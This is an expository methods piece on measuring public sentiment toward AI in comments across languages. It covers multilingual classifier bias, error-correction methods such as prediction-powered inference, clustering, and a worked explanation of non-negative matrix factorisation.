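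Small models are cheap and run on a team's own computer, but they are the riskiest choice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 judged claims against evidence correctly 80% of the time in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Since nearly all the claims were false, these figures mostly measure how readily the model rejected a claim. A model that calls comments negative less readily in Romanian than in English would make Romanians seem fonder of AI than they are. In *Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (2025), small open models also trailed far behind GPT-4o in Cantonese, Japanese and Turkish, and even the largest models had trouble with cultural nuance.

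Few of the newer tests use actual comments. *Sentiment analysis of cultural differences in online comments on popular news* (Hordiienko and Kormaníková, February 2026) tests three models against native speakers' judgements of 2,999 Czech and 3,086 Ukrainian comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most accurate in Czech, while all three did about equally well in Ukrainian, so a model's advantage in one language may not hold in another. The strongest LLMs of late 2026 are much newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and probably do better in both languages, but how much better they do in a given language needs testing.

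Dialect can affect classification as much as language does. Bengali has a formal written style and a colloquial one. For IndicBERT, a model for Indian languages, the average difference between the scores of Bengali sentences and their English translations was 57% larger for formal Bengali than for colloquial Bengali. For XLM-T, it was only 8% larger. Lia and Roy Dipta attribute the larger difference for formal Bengali to training text from the web, which is mostly colloquial. Colloquial training text should help models classify TikTok comments, but regional slang can be as rare in that text as formal Bengali.

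Many commenters also mix languages, which linguists call code-switching. Someone might write "este dibujo is fire pero AI no gracias" ("this drawing is fire but AI no thanks"). Language-identification programs usually give such a comment one label, and in a study like Wang and colleagues', that label determines whether ChatGPT translates it. A Spanish word list misses "fire", and a translator might take the word literally. An LLM trained on both languages can process the whole comment, so it seems the best choice here. Researchers should still check mixed comments separately, because good scores in Spanish and in English do not guarantee a good score on the mixture.

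### Tweets about AI in 14 languages

*Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers tweets from June 2020 to May 2023 that mentioned any of twelve AI tools, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot. After filtering, 6,864,568 tweets by 2,312,271 people remained. About 59% were in English and 21% in Japanese. Korean and Dutch had fewer than 30,000 tweets each.

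Murayama and colleagues doubted that a single model could handle all 14 languages, so they chose a ready-made classifier for each. They checked each classifier by hand on 50 tweets and found accuracies from 0.66 for Russian to 0.88 for Japanese and Chinese. With so few tweets, the true accuracy for Russian could plausibly be as low as 0.53 or as high as 0.79. Some classifiers had a neutral category, while others labeled every tweet positive or negative, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.

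The scores run from −1 to 1, but scores from different classifiers might not be comparable. Murayama and colleagues therefore ran each classifier on 50,000 random tweets from 2022 in its language and used the average score as a baseline. The table covers seven of the languages, and its last two columns come from the unrounded scores.

| Language | Chat tools | Image tools | Everyday tweets | Chat tools minus everyday | Image tools minus everyday |
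|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.05 | +0.08 | +0.23 |
| English | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.12 | +0.06 | +0.22 |
| Spanish | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.28 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.26 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| Dutch | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.53 | −0.41 | +0.24 |
| Russian | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.38 | −0.42 | −0.24 |
| Italian | −0.60 | 0.21 | −0.05 | −0.55 | +0.25 |

The largest difference between baselines is 0.81, between Spanish and Dutch. Spanish speakers are surely not that much gloomier than Dutch speakers, so much of this gap must come from the classifiers. Spanish tweets about chatbots look very hostile and Dutch ones mildly friendly until they are compared with the baseline for their language, which shows that the Spanish tweets are close to normal and the Dutch ones far below normal.

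Tweets about chat tools scored below the baseline in 12 of the 14 languages, and tweets about image tools scored above it in 11. This pattern across many classifiers is more convincing than the exact position of any one language. Murayama and colleagues suggest that enthusiasts dominated discussion of image tools, while chatbots also attracted people worried about their jobs.

A baseline removes only errors that affect all tweets alike, so it does not help if a classifier misreads how people talk about AI in particular. The words that marked tweets as negative included "dingue" ("crazy") in French and "impresionó" ("impressed") in Spanish, and both can express amazement at a new tool. Some tweets were also sorted into the wrong language. Two Chinese phrases, one about making quick money and one about not wanting to go to work, were among the most typical terms in the German tweets.

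Changes over time within one language are easier to trust because the classifier stays the same. Sentiment fell in several European languages around 29 March 2023, which Murayama and colleagues link to Italy's ban on ChatGPT. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development appeared at about the same time, so the ban may not have been the only cause. The ban cannot explain the low overall Italian score for chat tools, which had been around −0.5 since their release.

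### Finding the same topics in every language

To learn whether people in different countries have the same complaints, researchers need topics that cover all the languages. A model that works only with words cannot find them, because "theft" and the Spanish "robo" never occur in the same comments. Murayama and colleagues used Google Translate to translate all tweets into English. They also translated the English tweets into Spanish and back, so that every text had been machine-translated. Then they ran BERTopic, which groups texts by meaning.

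BERTopic found 4,420 topics but assigned 54.1% of the tweets to none of them. Some topics were international, such as one about Italy, privacy and the ban, which was among the five largest in Spanish, French, Portuguese, German and several other languages. Others were local, such as the sale of ChatGPT accounts in Arabic tweets. Some local habits also remained after translation. Japanese users added "kun" and "chan", friendly forms of address, to ChatGPT's name, and these words formed their own topic.

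Murayama and colleagues also ran a multilingual version of BERTopic on the original tweets, which produced 4,501 topics. Its coherence was slightly higher than the English version's, at 0.535 against 0.513. Coherence measures how strongly a topic's top words occur together. But most of the largest topics each belonged to a single language, and no common topics emerged, so the team kept the English version. The higher coherence is weak evidence for the multilingual model, since a topic made up only of Japanese words is bound to have words that occur together.

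The comparison may also be unfair to multilingual models. Murayama and colleagues say they based their multilingual version on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model trained on English text. If they did use that model, it is no surprise that their version failed to match a Japanese complaint with a French one, and a truly multilingual model might do much better. Such models can still cover languages unevenly. In *SCRum-9*, Li, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025) used a multilingual BERTopic model to select tweets about rumours in nine languages, but they had to drop this filter for Hindi, Czech and Russian because it would have removed too many tweets.

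### Why languages seem to disagree about AI

Suppose a classifier labels 30% of Spanish comments on AI art and 45% of German ones as negative. It may detect a larger share of the negative comments in German, which can create a gap even when opinions are identical. The people who use the platform may also differ between the countries. A real difference in opinion becomes the likely explanation only after ruling out both possibilities.

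The effect of the platform is hard to remove. China blocks Twitter, so people who tweeted about ChatGPT in Chinese either lived elsewhere or had got around the block. More than 40% of their accounts were less than three years old, an unusually high share. About 2% of the Arabic accounts that Murayama and colleagues studied had over 100,000 followers, compared with about 0.2% of the Japanese ones, so an Arabic average depends more on influencers than a Japanese one. People also tweet in Spanish from Madrid, Lima and Los Angeles, so a tweet's language doesn't identify its country.

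Using a different local platform for each country makes differences in attitude harder to explain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, compared about a million posts on chatbots and voice assistants, using Twitter for the United States and Weibo for China. Chinese users were generally positive and Americans ambivalent. Liu and colleagues discuss this as a cultural difference, but the two sets of posts also differed in language, platform, moderation and users. A comparison of Spanish comments from Mexico and Spain on the same platform would at least hold the language and the platform's rules constant.

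Gold labels, which native speakers assign to a random sample of comments in each language, can show whether the classifier caused a gap between languages. They show how often the classifier is wrong in each language and in which direction. Researchers can also directly compare the share of comments that native speakers label negative. If that share is 38% in both languages, the 15-point gap came from the classifier.

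One group of readers may also call a dry remark neutral where another calls it negative. Li and colleagues recruited at least three native speakers per language, trained them for 40 minutes and tested all of them on the same 60 English examples. Agreement between readers on a tweet's stance still ranged from 0.38 in German to 0.55 in Czech, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. To check for such differences between groups, researchers could add the same 50 comments, carefully translated, to every group's batch. If the German readers label these more harshly than the Spanish readers, some of the gap between the German and Spanish results comes from the readers.

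None of this is very expensive. Li and colleagues paid readers about $20 an hour, or $8,150 for 405 hours, and the readers made 18,280 judgements, about one every 80 seconds. At that speed and pay, having two people read 200 comments in each of ten languages would cost about $1,800. With 200 comments per language, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, compared with eleven for the 50 tweets per language that Murayama and colleagues checked.

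## How do classifier errors change the result, and how can they be corrected?

A classifier can label most comments correctly and still give the wrong percentage of negative ones. Suppose 20% of the comments on AI paintings are negative in both Spanish and German. A classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% in Spanish, but 70% and 25% in German. On average, it would label 22 of every 100 Spanish comments as negative (18 correctly and 4 wrongly) and 34 of every 100 German comments (14 correctly and 20 wrongly).

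| | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Negative comments found (of 20) | 18 | 14 |
| Other comments wrongly labelled negative (of 80) | 4 | 20 |
| Reported negative share | 22% | 34% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 74% |

German speakers seem 12 points more hostile than Spanish speakers, although the two groups feel the same. Collecting a million comments would not remove this gap, because the German estimate would still be about 34%, only with less random error.

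A classifier's accuracy does not show how far off its estimated percentage is, because missed comments and false positives offset each other. Suppose 20 of 100 comments are negative. A classifier with 94% accuracy mislabels six comments, so it would estimate 14% if all six were missed negatives and 26% if all six were false positives. A classifier with 74% accuracy would estimate exactly 20% if it missed 13 negative comments and wrongly flagged 13 others.

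Comparisons depend on whether the error rates differ between the groups. If recall r and false positive rate f are the same in both groups, then

measured difference = true difference × (r − f)

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives this formula. With the German error rates, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to 9. Errors that affect comments on AI and human paintings equally would therefore make a real difference between them look smaller.

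A classifier whose error rates differ between two groups of comments can show a difference where none exists. Wang and colleagues' published averages and standard deviations imply that about 33% of comments under AI paintings and 22% under human ones were labelled negative. Suppose the true share was 15% under both, and the classifier found 80% of those comments. False positive rates of 25% under AI paintings and 12% under human ones would produce the whole gap. This could happen if viewers of AI paintings more often write "insane" or "sick" as praise, and it can't be ruled out without gold labels.

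Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show that a highly accurate classifier can still distort a comparison between groups. They simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 on their scale. A program that made random errors in 15% of records gave an estimate of 0.62. A program with 93.6% accuracy gave 0.37, because it mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug. A third program, with 93.8% accuracy, mostly missed them in patients who did not take the drug and gave 1.43.

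They also had eight LLMs score pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 using human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 using the LLMs' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

### Correcting a percentage with known error rates

If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can work backwards from the reported share to the true one. The classifier labels a comment negative either because it is negative and the classifier found it, or because it is not negative and the classifier made a mistake. With p for the true share and m for the measured one,

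m = r·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20 for Spanish and (0.34 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.20 for German.

Researchers have to estimate r and f from a hand-labelled sample, and the division magnifies any error in these estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small. Suppose a team has 10,000 comments in each language and hand-labels 200 from each, of which 40 are negative. The corrected share then has a margin of error of about 4 points for Spanish and about 14 for German. The 200 hand labels alone would give a margin of 5.5 points, so for German the team would do better to use only the hand labels than to correct the classifier this way.

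The formula can also return impossible values. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to an LLM's judgments of whether pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers made similar points. The LLM had a false positive rate of 3.2%, so any measured share below 3.2% would be negative after correction, and the study set such results to zero. The 3.2% estimate comes from only three wrong labels among 94 pairs.

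Rare opinions are especially hard to measure because false positives can outnumber true positives, just as a detector removes mostly human comments when machine-written ones are rare. If one comment in 1,000 calls for a ban on AI art, a classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of just 0.1% would report almost twice the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows the same problem for harmful posts.

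Rogan and Gladen's correction assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in the corpus as in the hand-labelled sample. Error rates from English product reviews are therefore no use for correcting estimates from TikTok comments. A team can label one sample and reuse its error rates for later months if the comments stay similar, but new slang could make those rates wrong without anybody noticing.

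### Correcting a percentage with a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that needs no assumption about how a classifier makes its errors. Researchers label a random sample of the corpus by hand, measure how far the classifier's average is off in that sample, and subtract this error from its average in the whole corpus:

estimate = (average classifier label in the corpus) − (average of classifier label minus reader's label in the sample)

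A negative comment counts as 1 and any other as 0. In the German example, the classifier labels 34% of the corpus negative. In a random sample of 200 comments, it labels 68 negative, while the readers label 40 negative. The classifier therefore overstates the negative share in that sample by 28/200, or 14 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the corpus is 34% − 14% = 20%.

The margin of error is

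1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the classifier's labels / N)

where n is the number of hand-labelled comments and N the number of others. The German classifier's error is 1 for its 40 false positives, −1 for the 12 negative comments it missed, and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.24. The margin is about 6.9 points. That is again worse than the 5.5 points from the hand labels alone, because so many errors make the correction itself uncertain. In Spanish the margin is 3.5 points.

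An improved version, *PPI++* (2023), gives the classifier a weight, λ:

estimate = (average reader's label in the sample) + λ × (average classifier label in the corpus − average classifier label in the sample)

Setting λ = 0 uses only the hand labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The researchers' software calculates the λ that minimizes the margin of error. In the example, this λ is about 0.78 for Spanish and 0.31 for German.

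| Method, with 200 hand labels | Margin of error, Spanish | Margin of error, German |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 4 points | 14 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.5 points | 6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 3.2 points | 5.1 points |

A team can estimate in advance how much hand labelling a classifier would save. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of hand labels needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in readers' labels that the classifier's labels account for. R² is about 0.67 in the Spanish example, so 200 hand labels plus the classifier are worth about 600 hand labels alone. In the German example, R² is about 0.14, so the classifier reduces the number of hand labels needed by only about 14%.

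The method works only if the hand-labelled comments are a random sample of the corpus and were not used to build the classifier. If a team rewrites its prompt until an LLM does well on 200 comments, then uses the same comments to estimate the LLM's errors, it will underestimate the errors on the rest of the corpus. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise keeping the gold labels separate from the prompt's examples and any training data.

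### Reading some comments more often than others

Researchers may not want a purely random sample, because if few comments are negative, a random 200 would contain too few of them to study. Fang and colleagues recommend a gold-labelled set balanced across labels. This is sensible for checking a classifier, but researchers can't estimate the true share of each label directly from such a set.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, solves this by recording each comment's chance of selection. Every comment receives a corrected label:

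corrected label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here Y is the reader's label for a comment, g is the prediction of that label, R is 1 if a reader labelled the comment and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researchers would select it for labelling. An unlabelled comment keeps its prediction. A labelled comment also represents similar unlabelled comments, so the method multiplies its prediction error by 1/π.

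In the earlier example of 10,000 German comments, g can be the classifier's own label. The classifier labels 3,400 comments negative and 6,600 not negative. The researchers read 170 of the 3,400 (5%) and 66 of the 6,600 (1%). They find that 100 of the 170 are not negative and that 6 of the 66 are negative.

| Step | Number of negative comments |
|---|---|
| Classifier's count | 3,400 |
| 100 false positives, each counted 1/0.05 = 20 times | −2,000 |
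| 6 missed comments, each counted 1/0.01 = 100 times | +600 |
| Corrected count | 2,000 |

The corrected share is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%. Counting the readers' labels without correction would have given 76 out of 236, or 32%, because the researchers deliberately read more of the comments that looked negative.

Egami and colleagues usually obtain g by training a second model to predict the hand labels from the classifier's label and other facts, such as the comment's language or the kind of painting. They divide the corpus into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no comment's own label is used to predict it. A poor g makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

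The corrected labels can then go into a regression, a formula that estimates how an outcome changes with other variables, such as whether a painting is by AI. Uncorrected labels do the most damage at this step. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time, when they should contain it about 95% of the time.

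The method requires every comment to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for reading. If readers see only comments with at least one like, the correction covers only those comments. A team that picks interesting comments by eye cannot use the method, because the selection probabilities are unknown.

### When readers are wrong too

All these corrections treat the readers' labels as the truth, but readers disagree about sarcasm and mixed comments. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested what happens when readers make mistakes. They simulated 50,000 texts and a program that scored them all. Two error-prone readers labelled a random tenth of the texts, and an expert settled the label for some of those. They set the true effect of a variable on the label to 1.0.

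Treating the two readers' majority vote as the truth made the estimated effect far too small, and none of the 95% intervals from 1,000 runs contained the true value. A second reader helped little because both tended to mislabel the same difficult texts. The readers' errors had much less effect on the overall share of positive labels. The majority vote's estimate of that share was off by less than one percentage point on average because false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out, while the estimate from the program's uncorrected scores was off by 6 to 14 points. A study of comments could therefore report the right overall share of hostile comments and still badly underestimate the difference between two groups.

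Chew and Williams solve this by applying the correction twice. The expert's labels correct the readers' labels, which then correct the program's. In the simulations, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. In the two easier versions, the errors were 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone. In the hardest version, where both the program and the readers labeled poorly, the readers' labels added almost nothing.

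The expert also has to check some texts on which the readers agree, because otherwise the mistakes they share go unnoticed. A test on about 116,000 real comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave a similar result, although the correct labels there were themselves estimated from other readers' labels. If the expert misunderstands young people's slang, that mistake will also affect the method's results.

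### Keeping an LLM's doubts

An LLM can return a probability for each label instead of a single choice. For "This looks so gorgeous! Shame it's AI Art tho", it might give 55% negative and 45% positive. Storing only "negative" makes this comment look as clearly negative as "AI art is theft".

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether these probabilities improve results, using three LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B) on three sets of texts (opinion in news sentences, hate speech and protests). Without hand labels, the probabilities reduced errors in the later analysis in only five of nine comparisons. With a correction based on hand labels, they reduced errors in all nine, by 3% to 21% with prediction-powered inference and by 0.6% to 4% with design-based supervised learning.

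The design-based method gains less from probabilities partly because it already makes better use of single labels. With probabilities, it beat hand labels alone in all nine comparisons. Plain prediction-powered inference did worse than hand labels alone on hate speech for two of the three LLMs, even with probabilities. Researchers might as well store the probabilities, since this takes almost no effort, but they should not mistake them for the chance that a human reader would agree with the label.

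### How often the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion

Researchers who use LLMs have to choose a model and write a prompt, and several choices may look equally reasonable. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often that choice leads to a wrong conclusion. The study took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance, topic and hate speech, and had 18 LLMs label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

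They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with the LLM's labels. They compared the direction of the difference and whether it was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce. The table shows the results for the best and worst models.

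| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average. In one task, some model and prompt combinations led to the wrong conclusion half the time even with an F1 score of 0.93. Agreement among human readers did not predict the risk.

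A dishonest researcher could easily get a false result by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. With around 100 combinations for each hypothesis, some false results would occur by chance, but even with only the seven best models, researchers could produce a false difference in 70% of cases.

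Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using a limited number of hand labels. Using human labels for part of a corpus and LLM labels for the rest, without correction, gave false differences 30% to 38% of the time. Using 100 random human labels alone cut this to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also greatly reduced false differences, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Choosing the LLM that did best on the hand labels lowered the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

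These results may overstate the problem for a large comment study. A shift from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as a wrong conclusion, even if the estimate has barely changed. Error rates peaked near that threshold but stayed high far from it too, so such shifts explain only part of the problem. The collections had at most about 10,000 texts, and 1,000 hand labels could cover up to 70% of a collection, so the LLM's labels could add little. They could add much more in a corpus of 70,000 comments. The LLMs are from 2025 or earlier, but the basic lesson holds for newer ones because their errors can still differ between the groups being compared.

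Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers write down which models and prompts they will use before the analysis, then report the results for all of them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further and proposes that researchers commit to using a model that has not been released yet, so they cannot try out prompts on it first. A team that has already collected its data can repeat its analysis with several good classifiers. Wang and colleagues used only one classifier, so nobody knows whether another would have given the same gap between AI and human paintings.

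### Comments under one video are not independent

The margins of error above assume that comments are independent, but comments under the same video are not, because their writers react to the same painting and often to each other. If a popular comment reads "AI slop", many replies may repeat it. A thousand comments on one painting therefore provide much less evidence about attitudes toward AI art in general than one comment on each of a thousand paintings.

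Statisticians describe the similarity within a group, or cluster, with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if comments under the same video are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are all identical. With m comments under each video, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Even a small correlation matters when m is large. With ρ = 0.05 and 200 comments per video, the factor is about 11, so those 200 comments give about as much information as 18 independent ones.

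Wang and colleagues seem to have ignored this in their TikTok study. They compared sentiment in comments on AI and human paintings using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They report a statistic of −36.725 and sample sizes of 207 and 210 videos. A sum of ranks cannot be negative, so the statistic is almost certainly a z score, which is the number of standard errors between a result and the value expected by chance.

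With 207 and 210 videos, such a large z score is impossible. Even if every human painting had ranked above every AI painting, the sum of ranks would differ from its expected value by 207 × 210 / 2 = 21,735. The standard error is

√(207 × 210 × 418 / 12) ≈ 1,231

so z could be at most about 17.7, or about 20 if many videos had identical scores. Treating all comments as independent, on the other hand, gives a z score of about 35 or 37 for the difference between the two averages, depending on which of the two published counts of comments on human paintings is right. The test therefore probably compared individual comments. The standard deviation of 0.93 also fits this explanation, since averages of about 200 comments per video would vary much less.

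With about 204 comments per AI painting and 142 per human one, a correlation of ρ = 0.05 would increase the variances by factors of about 11 and 8 and reduce the z score from about 35 to 11. The z score would fall further if some videos had many more comments than others, which is likely. With ρ = 0.2 and very uneven numbers of comments, it would be around 4. The difference would still be hard to explain by chance, so the unequal classifier errors discussed above are a bigger threat to the finding.

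Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating one average per video and comparing the averages for the 207 AI videos with those for the 210 human ones, which gives every video equal weight. They can also use a cluster bootstrap, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did for its reviews. For the TikTok study, a computer would draw 207 AI videos and 210 human ones at random, allowing repeats, calculate the gap from all their comments, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval. Wang and colleagues allowed up to five works per painter, so drawing painters instead of videos would be safer still.

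Corrections that use hand labels also need to account for clustering. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested PPI++ on television news, where a face recognition program identified politicians on screen. The standard 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time, while their cluster-robust version could reach 95%. Their version assumes that clusters are independent and that every item within a cluster has the same chance of being hand-labeled. They also show that precision depends on how researchers spread the labels across clusters. For TikTok comments, labeling one comment under each of 200 videos would usually give a much more precise estimate than labeling 200 comments under one video.

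The TikTok study reports 19,071 negative comments, which would put the average under AI paintings at 0.10 at most, not the published 0.30. If that count and the average of 0.53 under human paintings are both right, the gap is at least 0.43, almost twice the published 0.23. Wang and colleagues also write that their third hypothesis, that people express more negative emotions under AI paintings, "is rejected", although their numbers support it. They may have meant that they rejected the assumption that there is no difference.

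## How does non-negative matrix factorisation find topics?

Wang and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to sort the 19,071 "negative" comments under AI paintings into 14 topics. NMF needs no labelled examples and relies only on which words occur together in the same comments. It replaces the collection with two much smaller tables, one listing the words of each topic and the other showing how much of each topic each comment contains.

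### From comments to a table

The method starts from a table, V, with one row per comment and one column per word. In the simplest version, each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the comment. The table ignores word order, so "AI copied artists" and "artists copied AI" have identical rows. *Feature extraction*, a user guide for the free software library scikit-learn, suggests keeping some of the order by giving pairs of neighbouring words their own columns, though this makes the table much larger.

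Nearly all the cells in the table are zero. For example, if the TikTok comments use 5,000 different words and each comment contains ten of them, 99.8% of the cells are zero. People rarely repeat a word in such a short comment, so almost every other cell is 1, and the table records little more than which words each comment contains.

Words like "the" and "ai" occur in so many comments that they say little about any one of them. Researchers therefore often replace the counts with tf-idf weights, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". In scikit-learn's version, with n comments of which d contain the word,

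weight = count × (ln((1 + n) / (1 + d)) + 1)

If 10,000 of the 19,071 comments contain "ai" and 50 contain "theft", one occurrence of "ai" has a weight of 1.6 and one of "theft" 6.9. The software also divides each row by the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so that long texts do not dominate. With "is" removed, the comment "AI is theft" then has weights of 0.23 for "ai" and 0.97 for "theft".

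In long documents, tf-idf also reflects how often a word is repeated. In short comments, where the counts are all 0 or 1, only the words' rarity matters. Because of the division, the one-word comment "cute" gets a weight of 1 for "cute", however common the word is, while each word in a comment of ten equally rare words gets about 0.32. One-word comments therefore influence the topics as much as long ones do. According to scikit-learn's documentation, tf-idf values are likely to be noisy for very short texts, and plain 0/1 markers are more stable. Wang and colleagues do not report which kind of table they used.

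### Two small tables in place of a large one

NMF approximates V as the product of two tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers. W has one row per comment and one column per topic, and H has one row per topic and one column per word. (Many papers put the documents in columns, which swaps the roles of W and H.) With k topics, the approximate value for comment i and word j is

(WH)_ij = W_i1 × H_1j + W_i2 × H_2j + … + W_ik × H_kj

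The program tries to make the squared difference between the two sides as small as possible:

error = Σ (V_ij − (WH)_ij)², summed over all comments i and words j

A row of H is a topic, which gives every word a weight. Papers usually print only the ten or so words with the highest weights. A row of W gives the amount of each topic used to rebuild one comment.

With 5,000 words, the TikTok table would have about 95 million cells, but W and H for 14 topics would have only about 337,000 in total. A topic can therefore reduce the error noticeably only if its words occur together in many comments. This is why Gillis interprets the rows as topics in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014).

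### Five comments and four words

The table below shows five made-up comments. It includes only four words, ignores their endings, and marks each word as present (1) or absent (0). The last two columns show W for two topics.

| Comment | steal | artist | pretty | colour | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "AI steals from artists" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. "every artist hates it when you steal" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
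| 3. "pretty colours" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. "what a pretty colour" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. "pretty colours but it steals from artists" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matching H is

| | steal | artist | pretty | colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Comment 5 has a weight of 1 on both topics, and adding the two topics together gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which is its row in V. The other comments' rows also match exactly, so the error is zero. As in the TikTok study, a person still has to name the topics, here perhaps "theft" and "looks".

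Forbidding negative numbers makes the topics readable. Singular value decomposition (SVD), an older method that allows them, also rebuilds this table exactly from two components. One contains all four words equally, and the other contains "steal" and "artist" with a weight of 1 and "pretty" and "colour" with a weight of −1. Comment 1 is half the first plus half the second, and comment 3 is half the first minus half the second. The arithmetic is correct, but subtracting words about theft is not a natural way to describe a comment about pretty colours. In NMF, topics can only add words, never cancel each other's, so each topic has to look like something people actually write. *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) shows the same effect with photographs of faces. NMF split them into parts such as noses and mouths, while a method related to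 SVD produced ghostly whole faces.

### From weights to percentages

Researchers have to turn the weights into percentages to report that a topic has a share of 7.65%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided each row of W by its sum in *Educational Short Videos*, a study of 2,169 publications. In the example, comment 5 is then 50% topic A and 50% topic B.

These shares depend on how the topics are scaled. If topic A were written as (2, 2, 0, 0) and all its weights in W were halved, the product WH would be the same, but comment 5 would become 33% topic A and 67% topic B. Researchers should therefore scale all topics to the same total before they calculate shares.

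Researchers also have to decide how to calculate each topic's share of the comments. If 100 comments are each 60% about theft and 40% about looks, averaging gives theft a share of 60%, but assigning each comment to its main topic gives theft 100%. Zhang and colleagues counted a publication under every topic that made up at least 15% of it, up to three topics, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they calculated their shares.

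### How the program finds W and H

The small example has an obvious answer, but a table with 19,071 rows does not. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, give a simple procedure. The program fills W and H with positive starting values, then updates all of W, then all of H, and repeats. For comment i, word j and topic a, the rules are

W_ia ← W_ia × Σ_j V_ij H_aj / Σ_j (WH)_ij H_aj

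H_aj ← H_aj × Σ_i W_ia V_ij / Σ_i W_ia (WH)_ij

In each fraction, the top uses the real table and the bottom uses the current approximation. If comments that contain a lot of topic A use "steal" more often than the approximation predicts, the fraction is above 1 and the weight of "steal" in topic A rises. If they use it less often, the weight falls. If the approximation is perfect, every fraction is 1 and the weights stay the same. The weights cannot become negative because the program only multiplies and divides non-negative numbers.

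For the five comments, suppose every weight in W starts at 1, topic A starts as (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and topic B as (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6). The approximation is then 1 in every cell, and the error is 8, one for each zero in V. For comment 1 and topic A, the top of the fraction is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the bottom is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2, so the weight becomes 0.6. Comment 1's weight for topic B becomes 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. Comment 5 keeps a weight of 1 for both topics.

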